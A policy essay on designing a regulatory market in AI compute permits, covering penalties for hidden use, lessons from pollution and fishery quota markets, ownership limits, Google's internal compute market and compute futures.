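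A finished model sometimes contains more specific evidence of which chips its developer used. According to ChinaTalk, an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, suggests that six leading models from four Chinese developers carry signs of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which those companies could have obtained only by renting or smuggling them. Such evidence could show that a developer had used chips missing from its register, though probably not how many or for how long.

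Staff are likely to be the best source on work recorded under the wrong heading, because they know what a project was for. Interviews with crew were important in New Zealand too, but they drew some of the heaviest criticism, since people who talk to researchers often have a grievance and rarely know how much the rest of the fleet is dumping. An AI company's former employees would face the same objection. Simmons and colleagues used the interviews to help estimate a national total. A compute regulator could more safely use tips to decide which jobs to inspect, then count the hours from the code and logs.

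## Setting penalties that make truthful reporting pay

Even a good audit won't keep Alder honest if the penalty for hiding research costs less than the permits it would otherwise need. Around 1990, economists began working out how large such penalties must be in pollution markets, and fisheries economists later applied the same reasoning to catch quotas.

### How large the penalty must be

Suppose Alder spends a million H100-equivalent hours on capabilities research and leaves them out of its report. It saves the price of one permit, p. If the regulator has a chance q of catching and punishing the omission, and the penalty is F for each hidden permit, Alder can expect to lose qF. Hiding the hours doesn't pay as long as

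p ≤ qF

The penalty per permit therefore has to be at least p/q, the permit price divided by the chance of detection. If permits cost $1 million and the chance of detection is one in five, the minimum penalty is $5 million per permit. If the chance is one in twenty, it is $20 million.

Malik (1990), in *Markets for Pollution Control when Firms Are Noncompliant*, set out an early model of this kind. In the simplest version, the company cares only about its average profit, and an audit always reveals everything it hid. Real audits miss some of what companies hide, so q has to account for every step between the offence and the payment. If auditors recognised a third of the hidden research and 60% of the penalties survived appeal, q would be one in five.

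The American market in sulphur dioxide permits met the condition easily. Stranlund and Chavez (2000), in *Effective Enforcement of a Transferable Emissions Permit System with a Self-Reporting Requirement*, note that permits cost $100 to $200 a ton in 1998, while the fine for each excess ton was $2,581. The regulator also deducted the excess from the company's permits for the next year. They calculate that an 8% chance of detection would have been enough to make compliance pay. Continuous monitors on the chimneys probably made the real chance much higher, and every company complied.

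Stranlund and Chavez also distinguish using more compute than one's permits cover from lying about it. If the regulator charges less than the price of a permit for an admitted shortfall, companies will report honestly and treat the fine as a cheap permit. So the penalty for an admitted shortfall must be at least p, and the two penalties together must be at least p/q. The regulator might charge $1.5 million for each missing permit and another $3.5 million if the company hid the shortfall. Without the second penalty, it would have to catch two-thirds of hidden use, instead of a fifth, to deter companies from hiding it. It must also keep auditing companies that confess, or they could admit a small excess to conceal a large one.

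With these numbers, a company that makes an honest mistake can still save money by hiding it. If Alder finds an error in its logs after trading has closed, reporting it costs $1.5 million per permit, while staying quiet costs $1 million on average. The regulator could let companies buy missing permits for a short time after each period ends, or raise the total penalty for hidden use to $7.5 million.

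### What changes when permits are for sale

Even if Alder is in a race and values a million extra hours of research at $30 million, it can get them legally by buying a permit for $1 million, so cheating saves it only $1 million. The penalty can therefore stay at $5 million instead of rising to $150 million. Stranlund and Dhanda, in *Endogenous Monitoring and Enforcement of a Transferable Emissions Permit System*, show that in a competitive market a company's own costs affect how much it uses but not how much it hides. The same penalty therefore works on both Alder and Elm, and the regulator needs to know only the permit price, which is much easier to find out than how much each company values an hour of research.

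The more developers value winning the race, the higher the permit price rises, and the larger the penalty has to be. If all five developers valued extra research at $30 million per million hours, they would bid for the 1,000 permits until the price approached $30 million, and the penalty would have to reach $150 million after all. A penalty fixed at $5 million would stop working well before the price got that high, because once permits cost more than $5 million, hiding hours would be cheaper than buying permits even if detection were certain.

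The argument also depends on someone being willing to sell. Birch might refuse to sell Alder a permit at any price Alder would pay, because it expects to lose more from Alder's progress than it would earn from the sale. Alder must then either cheat or do without the extra compute. Cheating gains it the whole $30 million, so the penalty has to be $150 million even if the last recorded trade was at $1 million. With only five holders, this could happen often. The regulator would also need to know how much the extra compute was worth to each developer, as it would under fixed limits that nobody could trade.

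Less severe problems in the market have a similar effect. Stranlund and Chavez point out that when trading is costly, a buyer pays more than the seller receives and so has more to gain by cheating. They suggest that regulators in such markets watch buyers more closely.

Laboratory evidence fits the theory fairly well. Murphy and a colleague had volunteers act as firms with different costs of cutting emissions, and compared permit markets with fixed limits. As the theory predicts, violations in the permit markets didn't depend on those costs. But volunteers who were predicted to buy permits tended to violate more than those predicted to sell, which the simple theory doesn't predict. Behaviour under fixed limits was significantly different. Volunteers playing for small sums are a poor guide to a company that thinks its future is at stake, so the experiment is better evidence of how permit markets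 work than of how large a penalty would deter an AI developer.

### How cheating hides a shortage

If hiding use is cheaper than buying permits, developers buy fewer permits and the price falls. Suppose the five developers would together use 1,250 million hours if permits were free, and 50 million fewer for every $200,000 added to the permit price. The regulator issues 1,000 permits and catches a fifth of hidden use. No developer will pay more for a permit than it expects to lose by hiding the same hours, so the price can't rise above the expected penalty.

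| Penalty per hidden permit | Permit price | Reported use (million hours) | Actual use (million hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $1 million | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| $3 million | $600,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| $1 million | $200,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

The reports look the same in every row. With a $3 million penalty, a regulator might see that a fifth of the penalty equals the market price of $600,000 and conclude that the penalty was just large enough. It might also think the price was low because developers found the cap easy to meet.

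Malik found that cheating lowers the price under most, but not all, plausible audit rules. Chavez and Salgado (2005) extended the result to fisheries in *Individual Transferable Quota Markets under Illegal Fishing*. They describe four Chilean ITQ programmes from the 1990s in which, as far as they knew, no active quota market ever developed. In the black hake programme, an earlier estimate put the illegal catch at up to 100% of the total allowable catch. Two of the fisheries closed within a few years because the stocks had fallen so far. Chavez and Salgado suspect that weak enforcement was partly to blame, but they don't test this.

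In their model, lowering the total allowable catch raises the quota price, which makes cheating more attractive unless enforcement also improves. Hidden catch then reduces the stock, scientists recommend another cut, and the price rises again. A compute regulator that cut permits every year to offset better algorithms, say from 1,000 to 357 after the first year, would face the same rise in price and in the incentive to cheat with each cut.

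One remedy, which both pairs of authors discuss, is to set the penalty as a multiple of the permit price. If the chance of detection were one in five, a penalty of six times the price would be enough to deter hiding at any permit price. But if the true chance were one in eight, the expected penalty would be only three-quarters of the price, and hiding would be profitable at any permit price. Demand for permits would then collapse, and the penalty would fall along with the permit price. A minimum penalty in dollars would prevent that collapse, so the regulator should probably use both the multiple and the minimum.

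The penalty should also depend on how many hours a company hid, not on the percentage by which it exceeded its quota. Hatcher (2005), in *Non-compliance and the quota price in an ITQ fishery*, shows that percentage-based penalties can raise the quota price and shift quota from honest firms to dishonest ones. Extra quota turns a given excess into a smaller percentage, so quota is worth more to a firm that cheats than to one that doesn't. Twenty hidden permits are 5% of Alder's quota but 40% of Elm's, so Alder would pay much less for the same offence.

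### Weak penalties in New England

The New England groundfish fishery shows how small an expected penalty can be once every step of enforcement is counted. *Rational noncompliance and the liquidation of Northeast groundfish resources* (King and Sutinen, 2010) combined enforcement records with a 2007 survey of fishermen, managers, scientists and enforcement officials, and estimated that 12% to 24% of the catch was illegal, up from 6% to 14% in the 1980s. *Improving U.S. Fisheries Enforcement* puts the value of the illegal catch at about $13 million a year.

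Authorities in New England's fisheries detected an estimated 32.5% of violations and penalised 33.1% of those, so about 11% of violations led to a penalty. The average penalty was $20,455, but cases settled for an average of 53% of that, or about $10,800. The expected penalty was therefore roughly $1,170 for a trip on which illegal fishing earned an extra $5,500. According to Lenfest Ocean Program's *New England Fisheries Enforcement* (2009), a summary of the research, the captain of a mid-size trawler could expect a net gain of $4,334.

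To remove that profit, the authorities would have had to collect about $51,000 from each offender they penalised, or penalise about half of all violations. The detection rate is uncertain because it is based on people's impressions. Enforcement staff thought 24% of violations were detected, and fishermen thought 42%. Even at 42%, the expected penalty is only about $1,500.

Nearly every captain would have cheated if money were all that mattered. Yet fishermen thought only 16% of their colleagues routinely broke the rules, although enforcement staff put the figure at 35%. The Lenfest Ocean Program credits moral obligation and social pressure, both of which it says were weakening as fishermen lost faith in the rules. Those rules were mainly limits on days at sea, closed areas, net mesh and catch per trip, so this isn't a test of an ITQ. But it suggests that a compute regulator could manage for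 a while with penalties too small to deter cheating on their own, as long as developers thought the cap was fair and believed their rivals were keeping to it.

### The Surat trial

The best evidence on a permit market with automatic fines comes from Surat, a city in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 318 coal-burning plants, run with the state regulator. The trial placed 162 plants in a new market for particulate pollution and left 156 under the old rules, which capped the concentration of pollution and relied on occasional inspections. It covered ten compliance periods of four to six weeks between September 2019 and April 2021, with a break for the pandemic.

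Each permit allowed one kilogram of particulates. The regulator gave away 80% of the permits and auctioned the rest, and plants could trade them at prices between 5 and 100 rupees. After each period, plants had a week to buy any permits they still needed. The regulator then fined them 200 rupees, twice the maximum price, for every kilogram they hadn't covered. It took the fine from a deposit each plant had paid in advance, and the plant had to top up the deposit.

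Most plants deposited 200,000 rupees, or a little under $3,000, which would cover the fine on 1,000 kilograms of emissions. An average plant was allowed to emit about that much in a month under the final cap of 170 tonnes. So the regulator already held enough money to cover the fine for a typical plant that had bought no permits.

Plants in the market held enough permits 99% of the time. Before the trial, only 66% of plants met the old standard, but that standard measured something else, so the difference overstates the improvement. The comparison with the control group is more reliable, and it shows that plants in the market emitted 20% to 30% less. The researchers estimate that trading made a given level of emissions 11% cheaper to achieve. The regulator had fined a couple of plants after the first period, which Greenstone and colleagues think helped convince the others. Gujarat has since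 begun work on a second market, in Ahmedabad, according to *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter*.

Both groups of plants had continuous monitors. An earlier trial found that the monitors alone had no effect on emissions, probably because the regulator couldn't use their readings to penalise anyone. A compute disclosure with no penalty could be just as ineffective, though public embarrassment may matter more to an AI developer than to a textile mill.

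Because of the monitors, the regulator didn't need a large fine. A penalty of twice the maximum price is enough if the chance of detection is at least one in two. The regulator also promised to sell unlimited permits at 100 rupees at the end of each period, so a plant that couldn't find a seller could never save more than that by cheating. The same promise would solve the problem of rivals refusing to sell compute permits, but total use could then exceed the cap.

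When a plant's monitor stopped transmitting, the regulator filled the gap with assumed emissions, which it set higher as more data went missing, so a plant would lose permits by switching off its monitor. A compute regulator could similarly count any hours without a proper log as capabilities research and, if the gaps were large, count more hours than were actually missing. This would work only for registered chips.

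When permit prices turned out to be low, the Gujarat regulator lowered its cap from 280 tonnes a month to 170. That was reasonable because the regulator could see actual emissions. A compute regulator with poor measurements would have less reason to trust a low price.

### What current AI laws would allow

No AI law sets a penalty for exceeding a compute quota, but the maximum fines in existing laws suggest what legislators will accept. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to giving the Commission false information and to breaking the Act's main rules. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

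The table compares these with the $5 million needed for each hidden permit in the example, treating a euro as a dollar.

| Law | Maximum fine | Hidden permits it could cover |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, company with turnover of $20 billion | $600 million | 120 |
| EU AI Act, company with turnover below €500 million | €15 million | 3 |
| New York RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | Less than 1 |
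| California SB 53, each violation | $1 million | Less than 1 |

If Alder hid the 24 million hours that a 6% error in its research quota might allow, the penalty would have to be $120 million. The European maximum would be high enough if Alder's turnover was at least $4 billion. If Alder hid the 160 million hours that a 15% cap on research might allow, the penalty would have to be $800 million, and the European maximum would be high enough only if Alder's turnover was at least about $27 billion. The American fines are far too small unless a court counts each false entry in the log as a separate violation.

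A maximum fine is least effective against the largest offences. Suppose Alder can pay at most $600 million. If it hides 120 permits, it saves $120 million and expects to lose the same amount, so it gains nothing. If it hides 300, it saves $300 million but still expects to lose only $120 million, because the fine has already reached its maximum.

A company's assets limit the fine in the same way. If Elm doubled its research without buying permits, it would owe $250 million, which it might not have. A company that can't pay $250 million won't be any more afraid of a fine of $2.5 billion, so a regulator can't rely on enormous fines to make up for rare audits, though in theory this would save money. Stranlund and Chavez also regard that approach as impractical, partly on ethical grounds.

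### Fines that come too late

A fine also deters less if it arrives long after the offence. If Alder can earn 10% a year on its money, a $5 million penalty two years later is worth about $4.1 million today. A fast-growing company that expects its money to grow 50% a year would value it at about $2.2 million, and the penalty would have to rise to about $11 million to deter as much as an immediate $5 million fine. A future fine also wouldn't deter a developer much if it expects the research it hid to make it far richer within two years, or expects to run out of money without that research.

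A financial penalty also can't undo what a company has learned. A fishing company that exceeds its quota has extra fish to sell, but it doesn't get better at fishing. A developer that hides research may end up with a stronger model and better methods, which it can use to improve its next model while the case is still in dispute. Meanwhile, rivals may have broken the limit themselves to keep up.

A regulator could order the company to stop using any model it had trained with hidden compute. The US Federal Trade Commission did something similar in 2021 when it made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete algorithms developed with users' photos. Such an order would remove much of the commercial gain, but the researchers would still remember which experiments had worked. For large hidden projects, finding the extra chips early is probably more useful than any increase in the fine.

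### Deposits, deductions and loss of quota

Christoph proposes escalating penalties for his compute permits but gives no amounts. Escalation works well against companies that make small, repeated mistakes, but badly against a developer that needs to cheat only once to get ahead. The penalty for a first deliberate offence therefore has to meet the basic condition.

A deposit makes a fine easier to collect and keeps a company from taking on a penalty it can't pay. If the deposit had to cover a full period's quota, as in Surat, Alder would have to put down $2 billion with yearly settlement but only about $167 million with monthly settlement. Elm would put down about $21 million with monthly settlement. The regulator could pay interest on the deposits to reduce the burden. But the smaller deposits would be enough only if auditors finished their checks every month, and they would probably take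 much longer to find mislabelled research. A deposit covering about six months of quota would be safer, at $1 billion for Alder, though a new company would struggle to raise the money for its own.

Deducting permits from next year's quota has some advantages over a fine. The penalty's value follows the permit price, so nobody has to adjust it. The regulator also keeps the accounts, so it doesn't have to collect any money. If the chance of detection is one in five, the regulator could take five permits for every one the company hid. If Alder hid 24 permits, it would lose 120 of the next year's 400. Alder could buy replacements if others would sell, in which case the deduction would work like a fine at next year's price. Otherwise, Alder would have to do less research, which is closer to what the regulator wanted.

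In a fishery, a deduction can also help repair the damage, because the fish a boat leaves in the sea next year replace some of those it shouldn't have caught, but using less compute next year doesn't reverse this year's research. Deductions also can't exceed what the company is due to receive. If the cap had fallen to 357 permits, Alder's quota would be 143, and a breach of more than 28 permits would use it all up. A developer that bought its permits at auction each year would have no quota to deduct from.

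Loss of quota is the heaviest of these penalties. NOAA enforces federal fishing rules in the United States, and its *Penalty Policy* (2019) provides for permit sanctions as well as fines, aiming to remove any economic incentive to break the rules. King and Sutinen went further and proposed that offenders lose all of their fishing privileges for some violations. If Alder's lasting share were worth ten times the annual price of its permits, losing it would cost $4 billion. With a one-in-five chance of detection, the expected loss would exceed what Alder could save by hiding even its whole quota for a year.

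A regulator might not carry out a threat to take away a developer's quota permanently, because closing one of five leading developers would harm its customers and employees and leave the other four with more power. The threat would be easier to carry out if the quota covered only capabilities research, since a developer that lost it could still sell its existing models. The regulator could also suspend the quota for a year or two before taking it away permanently. But a suspended developer would have idle chips, skilled researchers and little quota left to lose, so auditors would have to watch it more closely than the others.

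Severe penalties are also risky when the rules are vague. In New England, enforcement staff thought only about half of violations were intentional, and the other groups thought even fewer were. The Lenfest Ocean Program warns that uniformly severe penalties can make a system seem unfair and reduce voluntary compliance. Developers would also make honest mistakes when labelling research, and with $5 million at stake for each permit, they might avoid safety projects that an auditor could mistake for capabilities research.

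The best standard penalty for hidden compute use would probably be to deduct permits at a multiple of the hidden amount. If a company reported its own error, the regulator could deduct only slightly more than the company had overused. Deposits would be most useful for small developers and for schemes that auction permits every year. The regulator should reserve suspension or loss of quota for cases with clear evidence of intent, such as unregistered chips or altered logs, where it doesn't have to determine a research project's real purpose.

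## Allowing trade and watching who ends up with the permits

The penalties worked out so far assume that a developer short of permits can buy more. But trade also lets a few companies collect most of the permits, as has happened in several fisheries.

### One sale between two developers

Suppose Birch would gain $1.6 million from another million hours of capabilities research, while the least useful million hours at Dogwood brings in only $600,000. At $1 million a permit, both do better if Dogwood sells one to Birch. Each further permit is worth less to Birch and more to Dogwood. If the changes are $30,000 and $20,000 per permit, both values reach $1 million after 20 permits, and trading stops. Birch is then about $6 million better off and Dogwood about $4 million. Birch has 320 permits, Dogwood has 80, and the total is still 1,000.

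Trade also changes who has a reason to cheat. Suppose the penalty is too small, so that a developer expects to lose only $800,000 for every million hours it hides. Without trade, Dogwood stays honest and Birch hides about 27 million hours. With trade, the permit price settles at the expected penalty. Dogwood sells ten permits, and the two developers together exceed their permits by about 17 million hours instead of 27 million.

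So trade helps even when the penalty is too small. But Dogwood, which had no reason to hide anything before, could now hide a few hours and sell the permits it should have used for them. An auditor who used to concentrate on Birch would have to watch both.

### Quota prices and trading in New Zealand

The best evidence on whether such a market works comes from New Zealand, where the government records every sale and lease of fishing quota. *Fishing quota markets* (Newell, Sanchirico and Kerr, 2005) studies 15 years of these records, covering 33 species and more than 150 markets.

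| Measure | Early years | Around 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Leases per year | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| Quota leased out each year, median market | 9% | 44% |
| Quota sold each year, median market | 23% | 5% |
| Owners who traded during the year | 22% | 70% |
| Average gap between a sale price and that month's mean | 25% | 5% |
| The same gap for leases | 35% | 25% |

Sales were most common at the start, when the least profitable owners left, and leasing grew steadily after that. Large companies mostly dealt with each other directly, while smaller owners used brokers, who charged 1% to 3%. Sale prices took more than a decade to become as consistent as they were by 2000, so a compute regulator shouldn't expect to learn much from the first year's prices.

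In theory, a one-year lease should cost about as much as the profit on the fish, which is their price minus the cost of catching one more tonne. Newell and colleagues found that lease prices did rise with fish prices and fall with fishing costs. The annual lease price fell from about 13% of the price of buying a lasting share to 7% by the end, so the price of a share rose from roughly eight years of lease payments to fourteen. Interest rates fell over the same period, which explains much of the change.

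Quota prices rose most in fisheries where the government had made large cuts in the catch. After adjusting for fish prices, costs and other factors, sale prices there rose by 9% a year, compared with 5% elsewhere. The researchers attribute the difference to recovering stocks and the departure of inefficient boats. A compute cap would produce only the gain from inefficient developers leaving, because leaving compute unused doesn't increase the future supply as leaving fish in the sea does.

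The price of quota also depends on what owners expect to happen later. Newell, Papps and Sanchirico (2007), in *Asset Pricing in Created Markets*, found that fishing quota sold for more when interest rates and risk were lower and when owners expected higher fish prices or lower costs. If a developer expected the next government to abolish the compute cap in three years, it would pay less for a lasting share than for three years' worth of permits, and so would have little to lose by damaging the scheme.

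Fishermen's opinions of the system improved as well. In a 1987 survey of inshore fishermen in Auckland, 66% thought that dumping less valuable fish could be a problem under quotas, and 40% thought enforcement could be. By 1995 the figures had fallen to 25% and 21%, but some of the unhappiest fishermen had probably left by then.

None of this shows that the catch reports were accurate. For the same years, the disputed catch reconstruction found about half the catch missing from the reported figures. A quota market can be busy and have sensible prices while boats dump fish, because traders respond to the catch that the regulator counts against quota.

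### Consolidation and leasing

New Zealand had about 1,800 quota owners in 1990, after several shellfish species were added to the system, and about 1,100 in 2000. The number of inshore owners fell by 46% from its peak, and the number of offshore owners by 19%, although about 90 new owners still entered each year. The median fall in owners was 38% in the fisheries with the largest cuts in catch and 12% in the others. Cutting a compute cap every year could similarly reduce the number of permit holders.

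Quota ownership became concentrated much faster in Iceland's cod fishery. Pálsson and Helgason's *Figuring Fish and Measuring Men* (1995) found that the combined share of companies that each held more than 1% of the cod quota rose from roughly a quarter to about half in the decade after 1984. Small boats increasingly fished on quota that belonged to the large companies. Icelanders began calling these arrangements tenancy and the owners "lords of the sea". By around 2020, the ten largest companies held more than half of the country's quota across all species.

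The halibut fishery in British Columbia is the best-known case of leasing. *The Elephant in the Room* (Pinkerton and Edwards, 2009) reported that boats caught about a fifth of the halibut on leased quota in 1993 and almost four-fifths in 2006. Lease fees were around 70% of what the fish sold for. On a catch worth $100,000, the skipper would pay about $70,000 to the quota owner and have $30,000 left for fuel, bait, crew, repairs and his own income. If he also paid for monitoring, at about 3% of the value of the fish, that would take a tenth of the $30,000.

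### The dispute over leasing

Pinkerton and Edwards argue that economists who praised the halibut fishery had overlooked these costs. Their argument also weakens the claim that quota gives fishermen a reason to look after the stock. A skipper who leases quota for a year gains nothing if the stock grows later, and high fees leave him short of money. The owner does gain from a healthy stock, but may live far from the sea and never see the fish the boat throws back.

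Bruce Turris, a fisheries consultant who had worked on the halibut programme, disputed their account in a rejoinder the following year. Defenders of leasing rightly point out that it lets a skipper fish without having to buy a lasting share he can't afford. A boat that catches the wrong species by accident can also lease quota for it instead of dumping it. High fees aren't necessarily a sign of failure, because in theory a lease should cost whatever remains after the cost of fishing. If quota leases for 70% of the value of the fish, the boats that set the price can apparently cover their fishing costs with the other 30%. Newell and colleagues cite an estimate that the halibut fishery's economic gains could have been five times larger if the early rules hadn't restricted transfers.

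The disagreement is partly about fairness, and Pinkerton and Edwards have a strong case there, since someone who received quota free can collect most of the value of another person's catch. Their point about care for the stock is weaker when the owner is small. In the earlier example, an extra tonne caught today reduces future catches by two tonnes. An owner with 40% of the quota would bear 800 kilograms of that loss, while an owner with 0.5% would bear 10 kilograms. A lessee bears none of it, but a difference of 10 kilograms is hardly enough to make the small owner keep to the limit if a lessee would cheat.

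The logbook audit is also evidence against the idea that lessees report badly. Halibut boats were part of the British Columbia fleet whose logs closely matched the video in 2008–09, when most halibut quota was leased, so good monitoring seems to matter more than who owns the quota.

With compute, leasing might create owners who want strict enforcement. Suppose an investment fund bought Elm's share and leased the permits to developers. Hidden compute use lowers the permit price, so the fund would lose money whenever a developer cheated. It would also want the regulator to keep the cap tight, whereas a developer might lobby for a looser one. But the fund couldn't see the developers' logs and could do little beyond pressing for better audits.

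Leasing would make penalties harder to apply, because a developer that leased all of its permits would have no quota to lose. The same is true of a developer that bought its permits at auction each year. The regulator could require a larger deposit from the lessee, or make the owner forfeit permits if the lessee cheated. Forfeiture would give owners a reason to choose lessees carefully, but they might then refuse to lease to new companies.

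### Ownership limits

Most governments with large quota systems limit how much one company may hold. Icelandic law sets the limit at 12% of the total value of all quota, with separate limits for particular species. The limit applies to related companies as a group, but for years the law treated companies as related mainly when one owned a majority of the other or actually controlled it. A company with 10% of the quota could therefore buy 49% of a rival that also had 10%, and the two would usually count separately.

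New Zealand first limited how much quota a company could hold, then replaced this with a limit on ownership in a 1996 law. A company at an ownership limit can still grow by leasing quota. Alaska's halibut fishery goes further and requires most owners to be aboard when their quota is fished. People and companies that received quota at the start were exempt and could hire skippers, and some kept buying quota and hiring skippers to fish it. In 2014 the regulator stopped them from using hired skippers for most quota bought after February 2010.

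A compute regulator would probably need two limits on permit holdings, plus a public register of owners and lessees. One limit, meant to stop any developer from getting too far ahead, would count every permit a developer could use, including leased ones. The other, meant to stop any company from controlling the price, would count every permit a company owned, including those it leased to others.

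Fishery limits are much too low to copy. If no developer could hold more than 12% of the permits, five developers could hold at most 60%, and the other 400 permits would go unused or go to somebody else. A limit of 40% would let Alder keep the permits it has but prevent it from buying more.

Related companies would be harder to deal with than in fishing. Google and Amazon develop their own AI models, but both have also invested in Anthropic and sell it computing power. A rule that counted only majority ownership would treat all three as independent. A developer could also get around a limit by buying a rival outright, so permits should probably not transfer in a merger without the regulator's approval.

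### Concentration and hoarding among five developers

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding up the results. A market held entirely by one company scores 10,000. Newell and colleagues call a market concentrated if it scores above 1,800, and about a quarter of New Zealand's quota markets were above that level throughout.

| Situation | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Dogwood | Elm | Index |
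|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting permits | 400 | 300 | 150 | 100 | 50 | 2,850 |
| Birch buys 20 from Dogwood | 400 | 320 | 150 | 80 | 50 | 2,938 |
| Alder buys out Dogwood and Elm | 550 | 300 | 150 | 0 | 0 | 4,150 |
| Equal shares | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 2,000 |

Even equal shares give 2,000, so no division of the permits among five developers meets the threshold. The regulator has to assume the market will be concentrated and design it accordingly. In the third row, Alder would control more than half of the legal research, although neither purchase would have changed the total.

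Concentration seemed less dangerous in New Zealand because fish sell at world prices. A company that bought up snapper quota could do little to raise the price of snapper abroad, and it gained little from a rival's difficulties. But AI developers compete directly. Suppose Cedar needs 30 more permits to finish a model, and Alder buys them for $30 million and leaves them unused. If this raises Alder's chance of finishing first by five percentage points, and finishing first is worth $1 billion, Alder's expected gain is $50 million, or $20 million after paying for the permits.

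A regulator whose only aim was to slow AI down might not object to hoarding, since it reduces total research. But other developers would soon stop trusting the market, and Cedar would have a stronger reason to hide its research. If the regulator took back unused permits to prevent hoarding, Alder could run 30 million hours of pointless experiments to keep its permits, and total use would rise again.

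Short-lived permits would help because Alder would have to pay for the block again each year. New Zealand let owners carry forward up to 10% of their quota, and the same rule would let Alder carry forward 40 permits. A stricter limit seems sensible with so few holders. The regulator could also set aside a few permits at each auction and sell them only to developers that had run short.

A market with few holders also has few trades. The median New Zealand market had 47 owners and recorded about 760 leases and 110 sales over the 15 years. Five developers form ten possible pairs, and some of those pairs may refuse to deal with each other. They might make a handful of trades a year, each on its own private terms. If the regulator set penalties as a multiple of the last price, two friendly developers could trade one permit at a low price and lower the penalty for everyone. An average price from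 regular auctions would be harder to manipulate.

### Whether small developers gain by selling

Bornstein and Bedi expect tradable allowances to help small companies and academics, who could use compute efficiently and sell the allowances they saved. In the example, Elm could sell its 50 permits for $50 million a year. At New Zealand's ratios, its lasting share might be worth about $400 million to $700 million. That is a lot of money for a small company, but once Elm has sold all its permits, it can't do any capabilities research.

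Selling only the surplus is harder. Elm used 62.5 million hours in the baseline year and received 50 permits, so it has to cut its use by a fifth before it has anything to sell. To sell ten permits, it has to cut its use by 36%, to 40 million hours. A university lab with little past use would usually be a buyer, if its work needed permits at all.

Efficient developers may not want to sell their permits anyway. A company that serves a fixed number of customers has permits to spare if a better algorithm lets it do the same work with less compute. But research has no fixed amount of work to finish. If Elm learns to get twice as much from each hour of compute, an extra hour may become more valuable to it, and it may want more permits. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, Bornstein and Bedi's main example of efficiency under a chip shortage, used its efficiency to compete with the leading developers.

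Elm would also be selling to competitors. If Alder were the only serious buyer, it could offer well below $1 million and wait for Elm to accept. An auction open to all five developers would get Elm a better price, though most of the likely buyers would be larger than Elm. Trade would therefore be more likely to earn small developers money than to help them catch up with their rivals.

### Google's Quota Marketplace

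Google already runs an internal market in compute quota. *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme et al., 2026) describes how the company uses it to divide several hundred thousand chips among teams that train AI models. Google used to assign chips every three or six months, which left some teams with idle chips while others waited.

Senior managers now assign each business unit a market weight, which fixes its total purchasing power. The units pay real money for this weight. Each unit's managers then hand out credits to their teams. If a unit with weight W issues C credits an hour, each credit is worth W/C in the wider market, so doubling the number of credits halves the value of each.

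Teams put their jobs in a queue, and software bids for them. Roughly once a minute, the system looks for the price at which demand matches the available chips. At a price of p credits per chip, a team that needs d chips and bids b credits receives the smaller of d and b/p. Suppose there are 100 chips. One team needs 80 and bids 120 credits, and another needs 60 and bids 60 credits. The price settles at 1.8 credits per chip, and the teams get about 67 and 33 chips. If 20 more chips become available, the price falls to 1.5 and the teams get 80 and 40.

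Sivan and colleagues compared this system with a conventional pool of about the same size and chip type. Jobs occupied 93% of the chips in the market and 75% in the conventional pool. Opportunistic work, which runs on whatever chips are free instead of on chips assigned by priority, took up about 6% of the chips in the market and 34% in the conventional pool. When new chips arrived, teams in the market noticed the low price and moved to them without an announcement. Google ran the comparison on its own system and didn't assign teams to the pools at random, but the difference is large.

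The market sends each team's quota to Google's scheduler, the software that decides which jobs run on which chips, and later charges the team for the chips it actually occupied. It therefore doesn't rely on teams to limit themselves, and they have no usage report to falsify. Managers settle disagreements about whose work matters more. The market's success shows that compute quota can trade well, but it is weak evidence about whether rival companies would keep to a limit, because Google owns the chips, measures their use and employs everyone in the market.

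Its purpose is also the opposite of a cap's. Google wants to keep its chips as busy as possible, and jobs without quota can still use spare ones. A regulator trying to slow research would want some chips to stay idle or serve customers.

The design offers lessons about hoarding and thin trading. A team's bids can't exceed a set multiple of its income, so it can't save credits for months and then flood the market. It must also have enough credits to cover its bid for the next two hours. Google first considered separate markets for each location, but they were so thin that prices jumped around, so it combined the locations into one market for each type of chip. A compute regulator should, if it can, issue one kind of permit for all data centres.

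Google's researchers also describe ways to cheat. A business unit could issue a lot of credits, let its teams save them and then issue fewer, which would make the saved credits more valuable. A team could also bid for a job so large that it would almost never run. The bid would raise the price for everyone else, and the team would pay nothing because the system charges teams only for the chips they use. Google's employees aren't supposed to sabotage their colleagues, but Alder would have a strong reason to try this on Birch. The trick would be much more expensive if developers had to pay for permits when they bought them, whether or not they used them.

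The theoretical case for the system also assumes that no team is large enough to move the price, which may be reasonable with thousands of users but not with five developers.

To copy Google's enforcement as well as its market, a regulator would need control over the developers' schedulers, so that a research job couldn't start without permits. This would replace most self-reporting, but developers could still mislabel jobs or use unregistered chips.

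### Compute futures are not permits

Several exchanges have also been planning compute futures, which are easy to confuse with tradable permits. CME Group (2026), the American exchange operator, announced in August that it would offer contracts tracking the hourly rental prices of two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the B200. According to CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026), each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or one chip for a month.

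Suppose Birch plans to rent a million hours of H100 time next spring and wants to protect itself against a price rise. It buys about 1,370 contracts at $2 an hour. If the rental price rises to $2.50, Birch receives about $500,000, which covers the extra rent. If the price falls, Birch loses money on the contracts but pays less rent. The contracts don't give Birch chips or permission to use them, and no cap limits how many contracts traders can create.

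| | Compute permit | Rental-price future |
|---|---|---|
| What the buyer gets | Permission to use a set amount of compute | A gain or loss when rental prices change |
| What limits the supply | The regulator's cap | Nothing, if a buyer and a seller agree |
| Effect of the regulator cutting the cap | Price probably rises | Price may fall, as developers need fewer chips |
| Who can use it | Developers covered by the cap | Anyone the exchange admits |

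As the third row suggests, rental futures would be a poor way to insure against a tighter cap. If the regulator cut the number of permits, Birch would pay more for permits while its rental futures might lose money. Birch would need a future on the permit price. Carbon markets have these, but nobody can offer one for compute until permits exist.

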